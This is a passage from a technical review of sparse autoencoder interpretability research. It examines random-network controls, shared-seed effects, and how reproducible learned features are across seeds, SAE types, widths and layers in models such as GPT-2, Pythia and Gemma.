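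They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model write an explanation of when each one fires. The language model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the latent fired on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer transformer from a randomized one by how interpretable its latents were.

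The noise control suggests that token identity explains the result, as in the earlier example of a latent for the word "nature" in a random network. The residual stream carries the word's input vector forward, so such a latent can appear at any layer, and "fires on the word *nature*" is a correct explanation that scores highly. If each occurrence of the word gets a different vector, the latent has no consistent vector to detect.

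Random layers can preserve sparse structure already in their input. Suppose an input vector **x** is a sum of a few directions from a list, **x** = *D***z**, where most entries of **z** are zero. A random weight matrix *W* turns this into *W***x** = (*WD*)**z**. This changes the directions but not the sparse coefficients **z**, so an SAE can still look for them. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks may *add* apparent sparsity. They passed both sparse data and plain Gaussian noise through a small random network, and SAEs could reconstruct both sets of outputs with almost equal sparsity. They leave open whether preserved or added sparsity explains more of the result in transformers.

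Of the matching measures, activation correlation is the most likely to be inflated by agreement that comes from the text. Suppose two random networks apply different matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, to the same text. Latents that recover **z** will fire on the same tokens with the same relative strengths, so their activation correlation will be close to 1. Their directions, $W_1D$ and $W_2D$, are unrelated, so their decoder cosines will be near chance unless a researcher first fits a map between the two spaces.

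Trained and random models did differ in how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread using entropy, which is zero for a latent that fires on a single token and ln 8 for one that fires equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as you'd expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise with depth. So matches between single-token latents are weak evidence of shared learning compared with matches between latents that respond to many different words.

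Interpretable latents don't require a learned dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a trained language model but restricted what the SAEs could learn. One version froze the decoder directions at random values, another froze the encoder directions, and a third kept each decoder direction's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above. In their main comparison, restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. Explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85, and scores for detecting and editing specific concepts differed by at most 0.03.

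Two SAEs with frozen random decoders would therefore score fairly well on the standard tests even though their decoder directions agreed only at the chance level, about 0.10 in Gemma-2-2B. Good reconstruction doesn't reliably show that an SAE has found the right directions either. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known, equally common directions in 100 dimensions. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the directions at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them.

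### Comparing trained models with random ones

Cross-seed agreement might distinguish a trained model from a random one even if interpretability scores can't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs from different seeds on GPT-2 and on a randomly initialized copy, using the same settings. At a cutoff of 0.7, roughly half of the latents from the trained model were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. On the random model, the stable share was much smaller and most latents were unstable. This contrast held over a wide range of cutoffs. SAEs on the random model could still get high interpretability scores, so the two measures diverged there, as Heap and colleagues' results suggest they would.

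This is good evidence that the stability seen in GPT-2 does not come only from the text and the SAE's training procedure, which were the same for the random copy. It is also a little surprising, because if each word has a consistent vector in a random model, SAEs from different seeds might be expected to keep finding the same words. One possible reason they don't is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents. The tokens of an untrained model have random embeddings with no natural clusters, so there may be many equally good ways to divide them among the latents, and the result would depend on the seed. If that is right, a dictionary with more latents than there are tokens could be fairly stable even on a random model. The control covers one architecture, so a study of another model or a much larger dictionary would need its own control.

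Lan and colleagues ran a different control for their comparisons between models. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights everywhere except the embeddings, then paired latents by activation correlation and filtered out poor pairs. The SAEs reconstructed both models' activations about equally well, with average explained variance of 0.75 for the trained model and 0.71 for the random one. But only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and those scored very low on SVCCA and on RSA, which compares the distances between features in one set with those in the other.

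The 1% is not directly comparable with the 20% or so of pairs typically kept in Lan and colleagues' main experiments. Those experiments used public SAEs, and the Pythia ones had trained on about 8 billion tokens, while the SAEs in the control had trained on only 100 million. Other comparisons using SAEs with this shorter training kept 2–4% of pairs, so most of the drop from 20% comes from the SAEs and not from the random weights. The similarity scores are more informative. Two SAEs trained from different seeds on the *same* trained Pythia-70M, also on 100 million tokens, had an average SVCCA of 0.376 at matching layers, well above the scores for comparisons between trained and random models.

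Both models in this control processed the same text and had the same embeddings, so shared text evidently doesn't guarantee high similarity. But the control pairs a random model with a trained one, whose later layers represent more abstract features. Two random models might be much more similar to each other, because both would keep representing individual tokens. Random matrices also roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so if two random models used the same trained embeddings, their token latents could be arranged similarly too. Comparing two such models would provide a stricter baseline for claims that different models arrange their features alike.

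### Starting from the same weights

Two SAEs trained from the same seed can have latents that match above the usual cutoff even if they learned nothing in common from the model or the text. Suppose a latent starts at the same direction **u** in both SAEs and ends training with a cosine of 0.8 to **u** in each. The two final directions are 0.8**u** + 0.6**v** and 0.8**u** + 0.6**w**, where **v** and **w** are unit vectors perpendicular to **u**. If training moved the latents in unrelated directions, **v** and **w** are perpendicular to each other, and the cosine between the final directions is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If each latent instead ended with a cosine of 0.84 to **u**, the result would be 0.71, which is above the cutoff. In Pythia-160M, SAEs with different seeds would begin with a best cosine of only about 0.15, so a match between them has to come from training.

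A shared seed would inflate agreement most among latents that training barely changes, so it matters how far latents usually move. Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE's reconstruction error levels off early in training, while its decoder directions are still close to where they started. They suspect that much of the reconstruction quality comes from small adjustments to random directions. Consistent with this, keeping every direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction reduced explained variance by only about 6%. This shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without its latents moving far, but not that every latent stays that close in ordinary training. Latents that match across different seeds must have moved.

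Paulo and Belrose doubt the SAE Match results in *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov) because the Gemma Scope SAEs share a seed. Adjacent layers of a Gemma 2 model have the same width, so SAEs with equal numbers of latents would have started from the same directions, with their latents already paired. The doubt is reasonable, but it rests on the shared seed alone. Retraining one layer's SAE from a different seed and repeating the match would test this doubt directly.

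Some evidence from GPT-2 suggests that matching between layers does not depend entirely on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues, who include Balagansky, trained 21 SAEs at each layer and checked which latents had a close decoder match in the next layer. Stable latents, whose directions recur with nearly every seed, were much more likely to have a match than unstable ones. Because these directions recur, their matches are unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights. The result doesn't show how many of the Gemma matches would survive a change of seed, since both the model and the type of SAE differ.

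Counting matched latents that have the same index in both dictionaries, like the two pairs among Ghosh and colleagues' examples, is an easy way to look for the effect of a shared seed. If two dictionaries of equal size have unrelated numbering, a one-to-one matching will contain about one such pair on average, whether the dictionaries have a thousand latents or a million. Hundreds of such pairs would be a clear sign that the starting weights still matter.

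The same caution applies to comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned version. Lan and colleagues used public Gemma SAEs to compare Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version at layers 9, 20 and 31, and kept about 22% of pairs on average. The two models have the same width, so a common seed could have raised overall agreement. But SVCCA was higher for layers that were closer together, and RSA was low except at matching layers. A common seed is a less convincing explanation for these differences, because if every SAE began from the same weights, the SAEs for distant layers started out as similar as those for matching layers.

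## Do two dictionaries trained on the same model find the same features?

The simplest test of recurrence is to train two SAEs on the same model and text, with the same settings, and change only the dictionary seed. The share of features found in both ranges from 30% to more than 90% in published results. Most of this variation comes from which SAEs researchers trained and how they counted matches.

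### A strict count

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training text, in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They counted a feature as shared only if it met the double rule described earlier, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to pick the same partner and both cosines to be at least 0.7. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

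According to an earlier blog post from EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, the cutoff is 0.7 because that value excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. The post describes the same model, layer, dictionary size and amount of training, but it reports that 53% of latents are shared instead of 42%. Training details can evidently change the figure by about ten points, so its rough size matters more than its exact value.

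Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would have no match in all eight. So latents must differ a lot in how likely they are to reappear, with some coming back in most runs and others in almost none.

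These results suggest that pooling runs may not produce a complete list of features. In a dictionary of 32,768, 35% is about 11,500 latents, so the nine runs together contain roughly 100,000 latents that turned up only once, about three times as many as one dictionary holds. The share found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that eventually reaches zero. But nine runs are few for an extrapolation, and the strict matching rule inflates the count. A latent whose partner in every other run has a cosine of 0.69 would still count as found in only one run.

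### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely a latent is to reappear in another run, using many more runs and a looser rule under which a latent reappears if its decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the other dictionary is at least 0.7. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, using 1 billion tokens in a fixed order for each. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and *k* = 64.

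The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable (a probability of at least 0.95) and 10% were unstable (at most 0.05). The remaining 38% fell in between, including more than a thousand with probabilities between 0.90 and 0.95.

The mean reappearance probability of 0.75, not the 52%, is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. A comparison of two runs measures the share of one dictionary's latents that appear in another, and the mean is the expected value of that share. For example, if half of a dictionary's latents reappear in every run and the other half reappear in every second run, only half are stable, but a second dictionary will contain matches for 75% of them on average.

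### The type of SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, so individual tokens can use more or fewer than *k*. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of *k*.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
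| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
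| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable latents, but they reconstruct worse than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. With about 60 active latents per token, the ReLU SAE leaves 17% of the variance unexplained and the TopK SAE leaves 11%. A less sparse ReLU SAE closes part of that gap and is still more stable. With 91 active latents, it explains about as much variance as a TopK SAE with 32, and 0.6% of its latents are unstable, compared with 5.3% for the TopK SAE.

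A dictionary can match TopK's reconstruction with fewer unstable latents. JumpReLU with 93 active latents and TopK with 80 both explain 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of the JumpReLU latents are unstable, compared with 11.8% of the TopK latents. TopK and BatchTopK give nearly identical results, and Gerasimov and colleagues think this suggests that the hard limit on active latents causes the instability, whether it applies to each token or to the batch.

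Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap on GPT-2 for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, also overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

These results fit earlier reports of very high agreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2's residual stream. When they compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some latent in the other dictionary. Paulo and Belrose suggest that such figures are high partly because the dictionaries were smaller than their own. Size may be part of the reason, but Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents, and the ReLU results above suggest that the type of SAE matters at least as much.

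Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also found that ordinary ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 learn similar features from different seeds. They report a distribution of nearest-neighbour cosines, not a percentage. They also trained "end-to-end" SAEs to preserve the model's output, rather than to match the activations, when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The features of these SAEs differed a lot between seeds, but became similar again when the SAEs were also trained to match the model's activations at later layers. Apparently, many different dictionaries can produce the same output, and fewer of them also match the later activations.

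### Width, sparsity, layer and training length

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia, two SAEs trained with different seeds shared a smaller fraction of their latents as the SAEs got larger. EleutherAI tried a much looser criterion, which only requires the encoder and decoder matchings to pair a latent with the same partner, whatever their cosine similarity. More than 30% of latents still failed this test in SAEs with 131,000 latents.

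Gerasimov and colleagues found a less consistent effect when they trained TopK SAEs of different widths on three models. Each cell below shows the change from 16,384 latents to 65,536:

| Model and layer | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% → 8.8% | 33.9% → 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% → 5.1% | 44.7% → 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% → 4.0% | 48.4% → 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% → 4.9% | 42.1% → 63.4% |
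| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% → 46.8% | 51.3% → 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% → 11.4% | 46.1% → 45.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 4.2% → 2.1% | 65.3% → 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 1.3% → 2.4% | 56.3% → 48.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.5% → 2.0% | 68.1% → 50.9% |

The stable share fell in seven of the nine settings, which broadly supports Paulo and Belrose, but at layer 4 of both GPT-2 and Pythia, the wider dictionaries were clearly more reproducible. Small differences in the table mean little, since the main GPT-2 experiment at layer 7 gave 9.8% unstable and 52.2% stable features, several points away from the figures here. The jump to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia is much too large to dismiss this way, but nothing similar happens in the other eight settings.

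Experiments on artificial data by Song and colleagues suggest why widening a dictionary could either raise or lower agreement between seeds. When they trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true directions, the latents matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. An SAE with more latents than it needs can learn several good approximations of one direction, and different seeds produce different ones. With only 80 latents for 800 true directions, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60, because no SAE could represent every direction. Agreement might therefore rise with width until a dictionary has about as many latents as there are true directions, and fall after that. Nobody knows how many true directions a given layer of a language model has, or whether a definite set of them exists, so this is only a plausible reading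 of the mixed results.

The effect of *k* is more consistent. Both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agree less when more latents are active, and in the table of SAE types the unstable share more than doubles between *k* = 32 and *k* = 80. But agreement can't keep rising indefinitely as *k* falls. Song and colleagues built data from 40 directions with exactly eight active at a time, and recovery of the true directions was best at *k* = 8. Recovery fell gradually for larger values and sharply for smaller ones, because the SAE had to merge or ignore some directions when *k* was too small.

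Features in early layers tend to be less reproducible. In dictionaries with 16,384 latents, the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. Gemma had a lower share but showed the same trend. For Pythia's feed-forward blocks, Paulo and Belrose found roughly constant overlap in the middle layers and less in the early layers and the last one. SAEs trained on feed-forward outputs overlapped more than those trained on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

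Paulo and Belrose found that overlap rises with training time, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the gains shrink as training goes from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell to 9.8% after 1 billion tokens and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share was still growing at 10 billion. Undertrained SAEs will therefore look less reproducible than they could be. Paulo and Belrose trained theirs on 8 billion tokens, though, so short training probably doesn't explain their 42% result.

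### The case that dictionaries can agree

Song and colleagues argue that researchers have become too pessimistic. Part of their case is mathematical. A dictionary *A* meets the *spark condition* at sparsity *k* if no two different combinations of at most *k* latents give the same reconstruction:

$$A\mathbf{f} = A\mathbf{f}' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{f} = \mathbf{f}' \quad \text{whenever } \mathbf{f} \text{ and } \mathbf{f}' \text{ each have at most } k \text{ nonzero entries}$$

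The toy dictionary from the first section, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), fails this condition at *k* = 2, because it can produce the point (3, 4) either from the first two directions or from the third alone. It meets the condition at *k* = 1, since no two of its directions lie on the same line.

Song and colleagues adapt an existing theorem about such dictionaries. For *n* latents, there is a set of

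$$k \binom{n}{k}^2$$

sparse combinations that settles the matter. If two dictionaries both meet the spark condition and both reproduce the data built from this set perfectly, using at most *k* latents each time, then they are identical except for the order and scale of their latents. A TopK SAE uses at most *k* latents by design, and its training reduces the reconstruction error. Song and colleagues show that the spark condition follows if the encoder can also recover every sparse combination from the decoder's output. They conclude that TopK training pushes SAEs towards the conditions under which only one answer is possible.

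The theorem shows that a dictionary with more latents than dimensions can still be unique, which some researchers had doubted. It offers no guarantee for real SAEs, because the formula gives about 10¹³³ combinations for 16,384 latents and *k* = 20, and reconstructions of real activations are never perfect. But SAEs need far fewer combinations in practice. For the small artificial dataset described earlier, with 16 directions and three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 random points, and TopK SAEs recovered the directions with an average cosine of about 0.97.

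The more important evidence is from language models. Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M's residual stream, with 16,384 latents, 500 million tokens and three seeds. They measured agreement between seeds with PW-MCC, the average cosine similarity between decoder vectors after matching latents one-to-one. TopK SAEs agreed most, at 0.82, followed by BatchTopK at 0.77 and Gated at 0.74. JumpReLU scored 0.49 and ReLU 0.47. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and two seeds, TopK was again highest at 0.79 and ReLU was lowest at 0.57.

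For each type, they tried several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. This fairly shows what is achievable, but a researcher who chooses settings for other reasons should expect lower scores. The best *k* for Pythia was 20, the lowest value they tried.

They also checked whether similar directions have similar meanings. They had a language model write an explanation for each latent in a matched pair, then used another prompt to get a rating, from 1 to 10, of how similar the two explanations were. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. The ratings cover only about 20 pairs in each range, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

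### A conflict over ReLU SAEs

Song and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs agree least and TopK SAEs most. This is hard to reconcile with the other two studies, by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, which both found ReLU SAEs more reproducible than TopK SAEs.

Latents that never or almost never fire are a likely cause. Training barely changes the direction of such a "dead" latent, so its cosine similarity with its partner in another dictionary stays near chance, about 0.15 in Pythia-160M. PW-MCC averages over all latents, including dead ones. If half of a dictionary's latents were dead and the other half matched at 0.80, the score would be about 0.47, the same as the ReLU SAEs' actual score. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more dead latents than the TopK and Gated ones, and that rarely active latents lowered the ReLU score. In Braun and colleagues'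 experiments, a typical ReLU SAE started with 46,080 latents and ended with about 26,000 that still fired.

Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, added a training term that revives inactive latents. At most 0.6% of the latents in their ReLU SAEs were unstable. Dead latents with random directions would count as unstable, so few of the latents can have been dead. If dead latents explain the low PW-MCC scores, the latents that ReLU SAEs actually use are very reproducible. Recomputing PW-MCC for active latents only would settle the question.

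The 30% figure comes from Paulo and Belrose's Llama SAEs, which used TopK, not standard ReLU as Song and colleagues say. The lowest overlap in this literature therefore comes from the type of SAE that Song and colleagues recommend, so choosing TopK is not enough to get high agreement.

### Why the numbers differ

| Study | Model and location | SAE | Rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
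| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward block | TopK, about 131,000 latents | One-to-one, encoder and decoder cosines at least 0.7 | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feed-forward block | TopK, 32,768 latents | Same | 42% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | TopK, 16,384 latents | Nearest neighbour, decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 75% reappear on average |
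| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | TopK, 16,384 latents | One-to-one, average decoder cosine | 0.82 |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | ReLU, various sizes | Nearest neighbour, decoder cosine above 0.7 | 94% matched |

Song and colleagues' 0.82 is an average similarity, while the other results count matches. In Paulo and Belrose's main Pythia comparison, latents whose two matchings agreed on a partner had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, and the rest averaged 0.33. The shared latents, 42% of the dictionary, are all in the first group, so the average over the whole dictionary is at least 0.42 × 0.72 + 0.58 × 0.33, or 0.49. You could describe the same result as "42% shared" or as "an average similarity of at least 0.49".

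An average cosine can also be converted, roughly, into a share of matched latents. Song and colleagues list how many of their TopK pairs on Pythia fall into each range of cosines, and 83% are above 0.58. Given those counts, an average of 0.82 is possible only if at least 54% of all pairs are above 0.7, the usual cutoff for a match. So between 54% and 83% of the latents have a match, a range that includes Gerasimov and colleagues' 75%.

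The difference between 42% and 75% is harder to attribute to particular causes, because the model, width, location and matching rule all changed. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs on layer 7 of Pythia-160M allow a closer comparison, because they had 32,768 latents, the same number as Paulo and Belrose's. In these SAEs, 57% of latents were stable. Since each stable latent reappears at least 95% of the time, two dictionaries would share at least 54% of their latents on average, still well above 42%. Gerasimov and colleagues' looser matching rule probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, as it ignores encoder directions and lets several latents match the same one. The rest could come from the use of the residual stream, the value of *k* or the training text.

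The 94% from Leask and colleagues is close to what Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU results would predict. In those results, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, so the average share matched between two dictionaries must lie between 78% and 99%. The 30% for Llama, at the low end, comes from applying the strictest rule to a TopK dictionary that is also the largest in the table.

### What each side concludes

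Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a universal list of features. In their preprint, they write that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed. They add that a dictionary's categories can be divided into finer ones, and that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger. The evidence for this divergence is weaker than the evidence for seed dependence, because Gerasimov and colleagues found exceptions at early layers.

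Song and colleagues conclude that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should treat it as an essential criterion for judging SAEs. They want papers to report a consistency score as routinely as reconstruction error and sparsity, and they call for shared benchmarks with known true features. They argue that even if a dictionary is just a pragmatic decomposition, it is more useful when its features are stable, because other researchers can't easily check a circuit built from features that change from run to run. They accept that perfect agreement on every feature is hard to reach with real data.

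The measurements are compatible with both positions, which differ mainly over what a dictionary should be used for. In Song and colleagues' best Pythia SAEs, about 2,700 of 16,384 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.58 with their partner. Most labels from one run can therefore be reused in the next, but one dictionary shouldn't be treated as a complete list of features, especially since Paulo and Belrose found that some latents missing from a second run have clear interpretations.

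## Which features fail to reappear, and why?

The latents that one dictionary has and another lacks differ systematically from those the two share. Most of them fire rarely, many track how words are spelled, and removing them has little effect on the model's predictions. The reasons they fail to reappear are less certain.

### Rare features

In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, latents that fired more often had closer matches in another run:

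| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine with match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

One likely reason is that rare latents get little training. At the rates in the first row, a latent would fire only 50 to 1,200 times in the 500 million tokens used to train these SAEs.

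Common features also crowd out rare ones. Song and colleagues built artificial data from 800 true directions in ten groups of 80, with the second group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. They then trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents that went to each group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group gets about 38 latents and the rarest gets one or two, so two runs could easily represent different features from the rarest group.

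In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for the same model, how often a latent fires is less closely tied to whether it recurs. The most frequent latents had a match in all eight other runs, and the rarest had none. Between these extremes, many unmatched latents fired more often than latents with a match in every run, so rarity can't fully explain why features fail to reappear.

### What the missing latents represent

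Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write an explanation for each latent in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, and kept the explanations that predicted reasonably well where the latent fires. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. For example, one unstable latent fires on words that start with "Tro", and one stable latent fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 classified the latents behind another 100 as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

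The emphasis on spelling is strongest among latents that almost never reappear. Among latents just above the cutoff for "unstable" (a reappearance probability between 0.05 and 0.10), "substring" and "phrase" were about equally common, at roughly 21% each.

Some unstable latents seem to respond to arbitrary collections of tokens. For example, one fires on words starting with "Rum", "mist" or "of". An SAE with fewer latents than GPT-2 has tokens must group some rare tokens together, and the grouping may depend on the seed, as suggested earlier for randomly initialized GPT-2.

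Other latents that fail to reappear have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose scored each latent's explanation by how well a language model could use it to identify the passages that activate the latent. Latents found in more runs had higher scores on average, but many of those found in only one run also scored well. One latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. According to its explanation, the partner fires on characters inside longer words, often in other languages, but that explanation scored 0.56, barely above the chance level of 0.5. In another pair, with a similarity of 0.27, the first latent fires on "the" and other common words in legal and formal text, and the second fires on punctuation and short connecting words. Their explanations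 scored 0.91 and 0.46.

Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs because the first explanation was good and the second was poor, so the pairs aren't typical. The pairs still show that a single dictionary can miss features that people would recognize as meaningful.

### How much the missing latents matter

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions depend on unstable latents by deleting some of them from the SAE's reconstruction. Deleting an equal number of stable latents would not be a fair comparison. An unstable latent fires on 0.18% of tokens on average and a stable one on 0.44%, so this would remove far more activity.

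They compensated by deleting four unstable latents for every stable one. Deleting 100 stable latents removes about 0.44 activations per token, and deleting 400 unstable ones removes about 0.72. If anything, this favours finding an effect of the unstable latents, at least by number of activations. The test then has three steps:

1. Choose *N* stable latents or 4*N* unstable ones at random, and set their activations to zero.
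2. Measure how much of the variance in GPT-2's activations the remaining latents explain.
3. Put the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measure how well the model predicts the next token.

They repeated this with ten random draws for each *N*. Since deleting latents also shortens the reconstructed vector, they ran a second version that restored its original length. In both versions, deleting unstable latents barely changed explained variance and raised prediction loss only modestly. Deleting a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage.

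Unstable latents make up about 10% of this dictionary, but at their average firing rate they account for only about three of the 64 latents active on each token. Losing them therefore has a limited effect on an average over all text. The effect could be much larger on the few tokens where a given latent fires, which the test doesn't measure. For example, a latent for a rare legal citation might matter a great deal in a legal document.

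Some evidence also suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues briefly trained a dictionary assembled from reproducible latents, some of the latents moved towards less reproducible directions.

### A shared region of activation space

Although unstable latents rarely match one another, those from different runs occupy much the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions the latents spread over, using the effective rank of their decoder directions. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions, which show how far the set extends along each of its main axes, then

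$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3. Values of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.9, because one axis dominates.

In equal-sized samples from the 96 GPT-2 dictionaries, unstable latents had an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 of the model's 768 dimensions (about 450 to 500), depending on how strictly "unstable" is defined. Stable latents had an effective rank of 0.80 to 0.81 of those dimensions (about 620).

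They then found that the main axes of the unstable latents in one dictionary accounted for nearly as much of the unstable latents in another dictionary as that dictionary's own axes did. A linear classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions also worked about as well on a dictionary from a different seed.

So the region is reproducible, but it covers more than half of the space, and any two sets that lean towards the same high-variance directions would overlap to some extent. A shared region is also compatible with both explanations from the first section. Each SAE may describe the same content with different axes, or the region may contain thousands of rare features, of which each SAE learns a different selection.

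### Eighty directions and a plane

The first explanation works in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, described earlier, where each activation is the sum of eight directions from a list of 100. We can write the list as

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} D \\ UV \end{bmatrix}$$

Here *D* contains the 80 directions in general position. The two rows of *V* span the plane, and each of the 20 rows of *U* gives the coordinates of one direction within it. These coordinates are arbitrary. For any invertible 2 × 2 matrix *Q*,

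$$UV = (UQ)(Q^{-1}V)$$

so you can change the axes of the plane and adjust the coordinates to match, and the 20 directions stay the same.

An SAE trained on the sums can similarly reconstruct them with different sets of latents. Suppose two directions of length one, at 0 and 60 degrees in the plane, are active together. Their sum has length 1.73 and points at 30 degrees. Latents at 0 and 60 degrees reconstruct it exactly, each with strength 1, but so do latents at 15 and 45 degrees, each with strength 0.90. A TopK SAE trains on reconstruction error alone, so this example doesn't favor the true pair.

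The true directions have a small advantage when only one of them is active, because a single latent can then reconstruct it perfectly. But a latent 9 degrees off loses only 2.4% of the squared length, so training only weakly favors the exact direction.

The 80 directions reappeared in nearly every run, but directions in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same split when they varied the dimension of the shared subspace and the number of active directions.

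Rotating the axes within a plane can't fully explain a figure as low as 0.25 if the usual cutoff of 0.7 applies. When four latents are spread evenly around a plane, every direction in it is within 45 degrees of one of them, which is close enough to count as a match. The learned latents must therefore have left part of the plane uncovered, or pointed partly out of it by mixing in some of the other 80 directions. In a large subspace, rotating the axes is enough to explain a low figure. Among 1,600 random directions in 450 dimensions, the closest to any given latent would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16.

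The artificial data still contained enough information to locate the 20 directions approximately. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations for which the SAE used exactly one unstable latent, subtracted everything the other latents explained, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's own latents were. However, explained variance didn't improve when they put these centres into the decoder and retrained the encoder, so ordinary training did little to push the SAE towards the true directions.

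### Concepts on curves and surfaces

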